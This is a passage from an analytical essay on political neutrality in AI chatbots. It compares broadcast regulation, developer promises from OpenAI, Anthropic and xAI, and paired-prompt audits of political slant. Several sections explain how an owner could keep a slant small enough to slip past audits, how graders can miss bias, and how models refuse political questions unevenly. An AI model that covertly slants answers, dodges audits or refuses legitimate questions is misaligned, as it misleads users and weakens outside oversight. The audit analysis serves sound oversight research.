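BBC programmes sometimes tried to be impartial by setting a climate scientist against somebody who denied that humans were warming the planet. In 2011 a review for the BBC's governing body by the geneticist Steve Jones criticised the corporation for giving marginal opinions on science too much attention. The practice continued in August 2017, when the radio programme *Today* interviewed the climate campaigner Al Gore and, in response, the former finance minister Nigel Lawson, who claimed that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The presenter did not challenge this false claim, so listeners were misinformed even though they had heard both sides. The following year Ofcom found that the programme had broken the rule on accuracy, which British law treats as a separate duty from impartiality (statutory text reprinted in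 Ofcom, 2019).

An earlier ruling exposed a gap between the duties of impartiality and accuracy. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary which argued that human activity wasn't the main cause of warming. Ofcom decided that the cause of warming was by then largely settled and no longer a matter of political controversy, so the impartiality rules didn't apply to the scientific parts of the film. It did find breaches elsewhere, including in the final part, on policy towards developing countries. The accuracy rule didn't apply to the science either, because it covered only news. The film-makers therefore had more freedom to dispute the science because Ofcom treated it as settled. An AI developer that promised neutrality but not accuracy would leave the same gap.

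### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in 2010 and rewrote the country's media laws the same year. The new rules required balanced news coverage and allowed viewers to complain to a regulator, the Media Council. When foreign critics objected, the government answered that other European Union members had similar rules. That was a fair point about the balance rule, since Britain, then a member, had one too.

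The problem was that the governing party, Fidesz, had nominated every member of the council that heard complaints that public television favoured the government. Parliament elected the five members for nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority, which Fidesz could supply without any other party. The council's president also chose the head of the fund that ran public television and radio.

Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, an intergovernmental body that monitors elections, analysed Hungarian campaign news. In 2018 they found that the public broadcaster gave the parties the free airtime the law required, but that its news clearly favoured the governing coalition. In 2022 they again reported bias, and concluded that it had limited voters' ability to make an informed choice. That year public television gave Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's candidate for prime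 minister, five minutes to present his programme, the same time it gave other parties with national lists. The broadcaster could cite its compliance with the airtime rule even though it slanted its news coverage.

There was also evidence of intent. In 2020 Radio Free Europe published recordings from the previous year in which an editor at the public broadcaster told staff that the institution did not support the opposition, and that anybody who objected could leave. Outsiders therefore had the broadcasts, a legal standard and the editor's recorded statements, but these made little difference. The observers could have reached their findings using international standards alone, and the government used the Hungarian duty mainly to defend itself against criticism.

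The Media Council was much stricter with Klubrádió, a station critical of the government. It refused to renew the station's licence because of administrative breaches such as late paperwork, and Klubrádió lost its frequency in 2021. Rival outlets were also disappearing. In 2018 owners friendly to the government handed more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. The remaining independent media could still report the slant but couldn't penalise it. The most important difference between Hungary and Britain was the independence of whoever judged complaints, because without it even well-documented complaints had no effect.

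### Where AI differs from a broadcast

Everyone who watches a broadcast sees the same programme, and anyone can record it, so a recording of a slanted report proves what the station told its whole audience. A chatbot's answers are private and vary with the wording of the question, the user's earlier messages and chance. If a user produces a screenshot of a slanted answer, the developer can reply that it was a rare accident or that the user provoked it, and nobody outside the company knows what the system told other users.

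Broadcasting's remedies don't transfer easily to chatbots either. Cook wanted to reply on the station that had attacked him because he could reach roughly the same audience there. A person whom a chatbot has misrepresented in thousands of private conversations has no way to reach the people who read them. Ofcom allows balance across a linked series because a regular viewer may see all of it, but a user who asks a chatbot one question about immigration doesn't benefit from a balanced answer given to someone else. There is usually no licence to withdraw, and so no established body to judge neutrality. A government that wanted such a body would have to create it, with the risks that the Fairness Doctrine and Hungary illustrate.

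Chatbots are easier to test than broadcasters in one respect, because a tester can't make a station repeat an interview with the parties reversed. With a chatbot, the tester can ask both versions of a question as often as necessary, as long as the developer hasn't changed the system in the meantime.

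## What AI developers have promised about political neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than a regulator, wrote the neutrality rules for their own chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Each company has published a test of how well its models comply. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, promises truth instead of neutrality. The exact wording of these promises matters because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised, and a company can attach narrow rules and many exceptions to a sweeping slogan.

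### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's main promise is in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. On questions of fact, they should rely on good evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, although they should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

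OpenAI says that when a question has several sides, its model should give the strongest arguments for each position and emphasize each according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria conflict when a popular belief has little evidence behind it, and OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each should get. The model's answer then depends heavily on whether someone classifies the question as factual.

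OpenAI also limits when its models can stay silent. It calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda", which is close to Fisher and colleagues' point about silence. A model breaks the rules if it changes the subject when a user asks about Tiananmen Square, describes the square's history but leaves out the massacre, or claims that it can't criticise OpenAI. Anyone can check for failures like these by asking the model.

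OpenAI's rule that the model must never try to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" seems the closest to a ban on steering, which OpenAI says includes concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. But the rule doesn't cover an owner who orders a change in the answers, because the agenda is then the owner's. Any protection against the owner has to come from other parts of the document.

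### Whom OpenAI's rules bind

OpenAI gives its fixed rules the most authority, followed by its system messages, the instructions of business customers who build products on its models, and users' instructions. The objectivity rule ranks no higher than a user's instruction, so a business customer can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business customer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the reply OpenAI considers correct is a firm no, followed by arguments against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the business customer's instruction.

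OpenAI's usage policies forbid certain kinds of deception, and the February 2025 rules listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include one against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. But an advocacy group could still run a one-sided chatbot on OpenAI's model without telling users that OpenAI's usual neutrality didn't apply.

OpenAI is stricter about its own products. In ChatGPT, customisation by other companies must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI also restricts itself through a list of "red-line principles". One of them bars customisation, personalisation and localisation from overriding any rule above the lowest rank, including the objectivity rule. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states more plainly that OpenAI will never use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise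 objectivity". Because this promise covers OpenAI's own conduct, using system messages this way would break it whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered the change or an engineer made it without authorisation.

That promise is unusually direct, but its explicit "never" applies only to system messages. An owner could also change answers through post-training, the choice of search results or filters. OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the Model Spec, so training one to favour a party would contradict its stated aim. The red-line principle also has an exception for legal compliance, so if a government passed a law requiring slanted answers, OpenAI could obey it without breaking the promise. The company promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, which would help users recognise state steering if the law allowed OpenAI to mention them.

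Outsiders also can't read the messages that the promise covers. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, says that OpenAI keeps its system instructions private, partly because of concerns about security and misuse. Kröger and Barkett's before-and-after test might show that something had changed, but not whether a new instruction caused the change or who wrote that instruction. For outsiders to find that out, an employee would probably have to leak the text.

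OpenAI has made the same promise about its own commercial interests. Its models must not pursue revenue or try to sell upgrades for their own sake. In OpenAI's example, the model should tell a user who is short of money and asks about a paid plan that the free one may be enough. OpenAI describes this as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or wasteful time on the site. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI rewarded in training, but they can ask its models for advice on OpenAI's subscriptions and on a rival's, and compare the replies.

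### How the Model Spec has changed

OpenAI's objectivity rule is older than the American government's campaign against "woke AI". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, lists it as a default in the first Model Spec, from May 2024, alongside "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI later moved away from the second default. In the October 2025 version, if a user says taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the model should argue for taxes. Replying that it isn't there to convince anyone counts as a violation. The newer rule is easier to test for symmetry because a tester can ask for persuasion in each direction.

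On February 12, 2025, OpenAI issued a major revision of its *Model Spec* (2025) and gave up its copyright in the text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the new approach as avoiding steering users with an agenda and defaulting to objectivity. The October version has red-line principles between the introduction and the general principles, but the February and April 11 versions do not have them there.

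OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe another change, made on September 12, 2025. Until then, OpenAI's fixed rules and its system messages had equal authority. The company ranked the fixed rules above the system messages, so that its own hidden instructions could not override them, and added the section that forbids pursuing revenue. The new ranking did not strengthen the objectivity rule, which remained a default. The red-line principles protect that rule against OpenAI instead.

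OpenAI revised the document again on December 18, 2025, mainly to add rules for teenage users. A further revision on August 18, 2026 clarified how a model should handle a false or unsupported premise, which matters in politics because people often build disputed claims into their questions. The release notes for these two revisions list no change to the objectivity rule, though both mention small edits. OpenAI keeps dated versions online, so outsiders can compare the wording.

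### Anthropic's promise to be even-handed

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 13, 2025) sets out the company's standard. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, use neutral terms where possible, and give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic wants each side to recognise and support Claude's account of its views, which resembles Stray's idea of equal approval. If there is no "empirical or moral consensus", Claude should try to represent several perspectives. Anthropic doesn't say whose consensus counts, so it keeps some freedom to decide which questions are contested.

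Anthropic also published some of the character traits it has trained into Claude since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to withhold personal opinions on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Naming subjects makes the commitment easier to test than a general reference to controversial topics would, although the list leaves out most disputes. The traits are also in tension with the promise to argue any side well. Claude is not supposed to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but the best case for a policy may alter somebody's view of it, and Anthropic is left to decide when that influence is undue.

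Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its own site, Claude.ai, including the instructions on politics. If an executive had a partisan sentence added, the company would have to publish it or post a false version, which would be much harder to excuse. Publishing the prompt can't reveal changes made in training, however. Anthropic's standards also cover only its own platforms. According to a footnote, business customers can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy.

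In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed by default, like a judge or civil servant, but to state clear facts plainly even if some people dislike them. When Claude informs or advises people, it should consider harm for which Anthropic could be responsible, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. It should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. These provisions address control by an AI's owner more directly than a rule about balanced answers does. But they are instructions to a model, and Anthropic's executives decide how to train the next one.

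The timing of Anthropic's statement gives some reason for suspicion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". A company that publicises its neutrality to satisfy a government might also change its definition of neutrality to suit that government. However, Anthropic had trained its models for even-handedness since early 2024 and had reported on political bias with each model since February 2025, so political pressure may better explain why it publicised the policy than why it adopted it.

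### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have made less detailed promises. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app call for a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without sharing their own. Since 2024, Google has also had Gemini decline many questions about elections. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects. Meta said it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and reported that Llama 4's refusals were uneven between the two sides on fewer than 1% of a set of debated questions.

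Seven months later, Llama 4 scored 66% for even-handedness in Anthropic's paired-prompt test, the lowest of six models. The two results are compatible, because a model can answer requests to argue either side and still write a much better case for one of them. Meta had reported on a narrow form of equal treatment that readers could easily have mistaken for a broader one.

Refusals cause a similar difficulty, because companies can describe both refusing and answering as neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. Refusing fits a promise not to volunteer opinions, since a quiz asks the model to choose a position. Under OpenAI's rules, however, a refusal without a valid reason is a kind of political bias.

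### xAI and the promise of truth

Musk stated a different aim in April 2023, shortly after founding xAI, when he said he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". In 2026 xAI marketed its chatbot Grok 4.20 as the model that doesn't equivocate. The company still claimed to seek truth, but it presented the restraint that OpenAI and Anthropic promise on contested questions as a weakness.

The marketing appeals to a reasonable complaint, since chatbots do sometimes hedge when the answer is clear. But OpenAI's rules also forbid false neutrality. In one of its examples, the model must answer yes or no to whether it would be acceptable to misgender somebody to prevent a nuclear war, and the correct answer is yes. The promises differ on questions that evidence can't settle, such as how much tax the wealthy should pay. OpenAI asks its model to set out the competing considerations, while a model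 that never equivocates has to pick one answer and present a value judgment as a finding.

Grok's answers may be more balanced than its marketing implies. An earlier version, Grok 4, scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, slightly above both Claude models. But if a later version wrote a strong speech for one party and a weak one for the other, xAI could reply that one party was right, and critics would have to prove that claim wrong. The same behavior from Claude would fall short of Anthropic's own standard. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since 2025, so outsiders can sometimes see what the company changed, but they have no agreed way to show that a partisan edit breaks a promise of truth.

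### How OpenAI measured its own bias

OpenAI made its most striking claim about its compliance in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on October 9, 2025. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question condemned "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one complained of an invasion and proposed using the military.

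The researchers looked for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** the model dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** it repeats and amplifies the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it emphasises one legitimate perspective or leaves out others, although the user didn't ask for a one-sided account.
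- **Political refusal:** it declines a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. OpenAI's staff refined the grader's instructions using reference answers they had written as examples of objectivity, but even these didn't score zero under the strict grading rules. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. When they showed bias, they mostly gave opinions as their own, covered the sides unequally or amplified the user's language.

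OpenAI reported that charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting this, which makes it more believable, and the result is consistent with the leftward lean that Potter and colleagues found. But it depends on whether the two sets of questions were equally charged, which OpenAI's own staff judged.

The company then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes, cover letters and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. It doesn't report what share of the responses concerned politics, and the rate of bias among political responses depends heavily on that share. An overall rate of 0.01% would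 mean that 0.5% of political responses were biased if 2% of all responses were political, but 10% if only 0.1% were. At 0.01%, a service that gave a billion answers a day could still produce up to 100,000 biased ones.

### What a company's test of itself can establish

A company is well placed to test its own models for political bias. Only OpenAI can sample real ChatGPT conversations, which outside testers have to imitate with invented questions. If OpenAI keeps the same prompts and grading rules, it can also tell whether a new model is more or less biased than the last. OpenAI's public definition of bias also makes it harder to deny later that an unjustified refusal or a one-sided summary counts as bias.

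Proving that it isn't steering its chatbot's answers is much harder for a company. The same people choose the test's topics, write the reference answers, supply the grader and decide whether to publish. A test built on party platforms would probably miss a chatbot that played down criticism of its owner. OpenAI also left out answers that depend on web search, and tested only American English in detail. It wanted to use the evaluation to train models as well as test them, which makes a later good score weaker evidence of neutrality.

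The choice of grader also matters. GPT-5 thinking graded answers from its own model family and may share their blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used to check Anthropic's grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. A grader with that weakness would be too lenient on evasive answers.

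People outside the companies reach less favorable conclusions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. These perceptions don't prove the models are slanted, since a partisan may see bias in an accurate answer. But a company that judges whether it has kept its own promise of objectivity faces the same doubt the BBC did when it judged complaints about its own impartiality.

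OpenAI has tested its models against the whole Model Spec and released the prompts so that researchers can study the results. It describes the set of prompts as small relative to the document and the result as a "low-resolution view". A few prompts per rule can show that a model generally understands what the company wants, but they are unlikely to catch a slight, deliberate slant on one subject.

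### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI has written the more precise rules, while Anthropic has given outsiders more of the material they need to check its answers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | Detailed, with examples of right and wrong answers | A short list of ideals, sample traits and the constitution |
| Test of political bias | Method, results and sample prompts | Method, results, full set of prompts and grading instructions |
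| System prompt | Private | Published for Claude.ai |
| Record of changes | Dated versions and release notes for the Model Spec | Dated correction to the published test results |
| Who graded the main test | OpenAI's own model | Anthropic's own model, with a rival's as a check |
| Business customers | May override the objectivity rule | May set their own values |

Anthropic's release of its full test has the greatest practical value, because a rival, journalist or political opponent can rerun it without the company's permission. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic also corrected the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35% and recorded the change on the page. This counts slightly in the company's favour, but the correction improved Claude's result, so it is weak evidence of how the company would handle one that made Claude look worse.

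Neither company has given an outsider the power over political answers that Ofcom has over British broadcasts. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed. An executive who wanted a partisan rule would therefore have to get it past many colleagues, some of whom might object or resign. But a determined owner could replace them, since they all work for the company.

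OpenAI can also give an innocent explanation for almost any breach. It usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within three months, and it acknowledges that its current models don't fully comply. If somebody discovers a slanted answer, the company can say that training hasn't caught up or has gone wrong, and this will often be true. OpenAI treats conflicts between a model's behaviour and the Model Spec as serious bugs, and resolves them by changing one or the other. It can act against the account of a business customer that deceives users. If OpenAI itself broke the objectivity rule, it could end the conflict by rewriting the rule, although anyone could see the change by comparing the dated versions.

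## How paired-prompt audits detect political slant, and what they miss

A developer can dismiss one slanted answer as a bug more easily than several hundred paired comparisons that mostly favour the same side. However, the result of a paired-prompt audit depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses and who grades the answers.

### From mirrored requests to a result

The tester first writes mirrored requests, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them. The requests should differ only in the side they take, because a ruder or vaguer request could get a worse answer for reasons unrelated to politics. The tester then sends each request many times, always in a new conversation, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance.

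Next, testers have the answers scored, usually by another language model rather than by people, because an audit may produce thousands of them. The grader gives separate scores for whether the chatbot refused, how fully it engaged with the request, how good its arguments were and how many caveats it added, because a chatbot can pass on one and fail on another. For example, its two essays on gun laws might be equally well argued, but only one might open with a warning that experts disagree.

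The tester averages the scores for each side of a pair and subtracts one average from the other. A chatbot that writes badly about monetary policy will write badly for both sides, so the subtraction removes that weakness and leaves the difference in treatment. If the chatbot is even-handed, the differences will scatter around zero. To check whether the mean difference is further from zero than chance would explain, the tester divides it by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. By convention, a result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as evidence of slant.

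### How small a slant an audit can find

The number of prompt pairs limits how small a slant an audit can reliably detect. Suppose the grader scores answers from 0 to 1 and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.4/√200, or about 0.028. The audit will almost always detect a true slant of 0.10, which is more than three standard errors from zero, but it will usually miss a slant of 0.03, which is only about one standard error from zero.

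| Pairs | Standard error | Chance of detecting a slant of 0.10 | Chance of detecting a slant of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 42% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.028 | 94% | 18% |
| 1,400 | 0.011 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The figure of 1,400 comes from (2.8 × 0.4 / 0.03)², where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, the margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it.

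Repeating each request improves the precision of the estimate only up to a point. The standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to a variance of 0.16. Suppose 0.09 of this comes from real differences between topics and 0.07 from chance variation in the answers. Collecting ten answers to each request instead of one would cut the chance part to 0.007 and the standard error from 0.028 to 0.022. Even a million answers to each request wouldn't bring the standard error below 0.021, because the tester would still have only 200 pairs.

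An owner who knew that auditors used 200 pairs could slant the answers by 0.03 and escape most audits. But seven audits that each used new requests would supply 1,400 pairs in total, so a small slant is more likely to be detected the longer it lasts.

### Anthropic's even-handedness test

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* documents a public test with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 American political topics. Each topic has nine pairs, one for each kind of request, and the two prompts in a pair take opposing positions. Some prompts ask for essays, stories or jokes, while others ask the chatbot to evaluate evidence or say whether it would support a policy.

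The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares both answers and decides whether one is better or the two are similarly helpful, instead of scoring each answer and subtracting one score from the other. It considers evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, and originality and craft in stories. A pair passes if the grader assigns a probability above 50% to the verdict "similarly helpful", and the model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. The grader rates refusals and caveats separately.

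In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused the most requests, at 9%, while Grok 4 refused almost none. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with about a third for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4.

The ranking of the leading models means little. A score of 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points if all the pairs were independent, but nine pairs share each topic, so the real margin is probably wider. Anthropic calls the differences among the top four very small. It also ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and the other models with theirs, although it had found that a system prompt can noticeably change the result.

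A chatbot can also score high and still be slanted, because the score doesn't show which side the failed pairs favoured. If 68 pairs fail, the score is 95% whether the chatbot favoured each side 34 times or one side all 68 times. Anyone who reruns the test can count the failures that favoured each side. A split as uneven as 44 to 24 would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

The score is even less sensitive to a slant on a single subject. If immigration enforcement were one of the 150 topics and an owner slanted every answer on it, nine pairs would fail and the score would drop by 0.7 points. An auditor looking for steering needs results for each topic, with more pairs on the topics where an owner has the most to gain.

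### Grok's fall from 96% to 53%

Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, even though xAI edited Grok's instructions repeatedly in 2025 and a New York Times test found that its answers had moved to the right on many questions. Both results can be true because Anthropic mostly tested how well a chatbot argues on request, and a chatbot with strong conservative opinions can still write a good essay for either side. Even when a request in Anthropic's set asks for an opinion, the grader compares how helpful the two answers are. The test would probably miss a change an owner made to what the chatbot presents as its own view. Anthropic also ran the test months after some of the edits, so it can't show how Grok answered before or just after them.

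In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's prompt pairs on newer models and got a very different result for Grok.

| Developer | Tested by Anthropic, 2025 | Tested by Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
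| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4: 66% | Not tested |

Phan and colleagues graded with GPT-5.5, and their model settings may also have differed from Anthropic's. Neither difference is likely to explain a 43-point fall, because no other developer's score moved by more than 6 points. The earlier GPT-5 also graded more leniently than Claude in Anthropic's own comparison. Grok 4.3 refused only 10% of requests, so refusals probably account for a minority of the failures.

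Another experiment by Phan and colleagues suggests which side Grok 4.3 favoured, which the 53% doesn't show. They had models choose between American policy proposals and placed the models on a scale with simulated politicians. Joe Biden was at −9.4 on this scale and the Republican Mitt Romney at 9.5. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 and Grok 4.3 at 3.0. Grok therefore leaned the opposite way from the other two models, but this doesn't show whether xAI intended it.

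### Covert bias and consistency training

Phan and colleagues mainly study what they call covert political bias, unequal treatment that a reader can't detect in any single answer. When they asked GPT-5.5 for the same kind of attack on Christianity and on Islam, it gave two answers that would each be defensible alone. It produced a long list of harms that it blamed on Christianity, but for Islam it declined to make a blanket attack and offered to criticise particular laws and movements instead.

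In one paired-prompt audit, researchers matched 50 subjects associated with the left with 50 associated with the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked models to describe each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, using five wordings of each request, for a total of 1,000 paired requests. A judge model then compared the rhetoric of the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques that includes loaded words, selective caveats and unequal demands for proof. The best existing model on this measure, called "sentiment consistency", was Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 47.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Grok 4.3 scored 25.2%. Models can evidently give both sides similarly helpful answers and still describe them in quite different tones.

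A second measure, "helpfulness consistency", can miss unequal treatment of the two sides, despite its name. The judge rates each answer separately and the researchers average the ratings, so a chatbot that fully helps one side and refuses the other would get about the same score as one that half-helps both.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For each topic, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged where the model's answers fell between the two, and answers near the middle received the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so bland, evasive answers received almost no reward. On other training questions, the reward depended only on helpfulness. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness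 consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's pairs, which are worded quite differently from the training prompts, its score rose from 82% to 98%.

A system prompt did less well. The even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for its website made Claude Opus 4.7 more balanced mainly by making it more cautious, raising its sentiment score by about 11 points and lowering its helpfulness score by about 12.

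If a thousand prompts can reduce slant this much, a developer has less excuse for saying for years that its training hasn't caught up with its promise. But the same technique could be used to steer a model's answers, because whoever supplies the two examples decides where the middle is. An owner could pair a moderate left-wing example with an extreme right-wing one, and the rewarded midpoint would lie to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their model would inherit any such imbalance.

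### Unfair pairs and unequal evidence

Some of Phan and colleagues' pairs are hard to defend. One matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and another matches the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. If a user asks how bad Piker and Fuentes are, an honest chatbot need not give equally harsh answers. A developer whose chatbot fails on pairs like these can reasonably blame the test.

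Testers can answer this objection by showing the pairs to people from both sides before the audit, much as Stray would have them judge answers, and removing any that either side considers unfair. They can also report the results with and without the disputed pairs. Comparing a chatbot with its own earlier answers reduces the problem further. A pair's unfairness doesn't change between March and June, so it can't by itself explain why the gap between the answers to its two prompts grew.

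Paired answers are harder to grade when one position has much more research behind it. In one of Anthropic's request types, the user asks what research supports a position. A grader that compares the evidence in the two answers may then fail an honest chatbot and pass one that creates false balance.

The best remedy is to test for symmetry only with speeches and similar requests, and to check answers to factual questions against an answer key. The tester can include equal numbers of facts that embarrass the left and the right, and check whether the chatbot states both kinds equally plainly. Someone still has to write the key, but the political disagreement is then about a short public list of facts instead of the whole audit.

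### Who grades the answers

A grader with a political slant may miss the same slant in the answers. Anthropic tested for this by having other models regrade a sample that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had graded. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These percentages make the graders look more reliable than they are, because most pairs pass and two careless graders who passed everything would agree completely. Anthropic also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.76 with Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, but only 0.55 with GPT-5. Even high agreement wouldn't rule out a slant that the graders share, and Potter and colleagues found that models from rival companies tend to lean the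 same way.

A better check is to test the grader on answers with a known slant. The tester writes pairs of essays in which one is deliberately weaker. The weaker essay is left-leaning in half the pairs and right-leaning in the other half, and the tester checks whether the grader identifies both kinds equally often. Swapping the order of the essays would reveal a grader that favors whichever comes first.

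Testers can also ask the public to judge slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, so the finding is hard to attribute to Republican resentment.

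Unlike Anthropic's score, these ratings show the direction of a slant. People rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's as the second most, despite Musk's own politics. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The xAI result, published in May 2025, is a useful baseline for Grok because it predates most of that year's edits. It also suggests that a model's slant may be the opposite of what its owner wants, in which case the owner can steer the model and describe the change as a correction.

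Because people may see bias in a true statement, Hall says matters of fact or principle may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions of slant. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat regularly, according to Harrison, and Hall doesn't think AI can yet predict users' perceptions accurately. For now, surveys are most useful as an occasional check on the models that do the routine grading.

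### Comparing a chatbot with its own past

To find evidence of steering, an auditor needs to measure the gap in how a chatbot treats opposing sides on two dates and check whether it has grown. A gap measured on only one date could have always been there, and a change in the chatbot's answers between dates may have affected both sides equally.

Detecting a change in slant between two dates takes more data than measuring it once, because both measurements contain error. With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.4 and separate samples, an auditor would need about 2,800 pairs on each date for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.03. Reusing the same requests on both dates reduces the number of pairs needed, since the differences between topics then largely cancel out.

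Kröger and Barkett's test for changes in a chatbot's answers is a useful first step because it takes fewer resources than a full paired-prompt audit. In one experiment, they added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's actual system prompt, which is much longer than the invented prompts in their other experiments. The test detected the change in all 37 trials with the edit and raised no false alarms in the 13 trials without it. They tried only one edit to this prompt, and it was fairly blunt. An auditor could still run the test every week on many topics and do a full paired-prompt audit only when it detects a change.

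Many changes will have nothing to do with politics. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and varied the wording to produce more than 12,000. Some questions were about the campaign's progress, so the answers could be expected to change. Others should have had stable answers, which made it easier to notice when a company had altered its system.

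Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the models' answers. Announced updates explained some of these changes, but others had no known cause. The changes were often mild, though they persisted across questions. The models are now obsolete and the exact rates of drift may be too, but the study shows why a change in answers is weak evidence of steering. An auditor needs months of records to learn how much a system's answers normally change, and should compare them with rival systems' answers over the same period. A shift in one direction is much more suspicious if it is larger than almost any in the previous year and no other company's chatbot shifted the same way.

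### Answers that depend on who is asking

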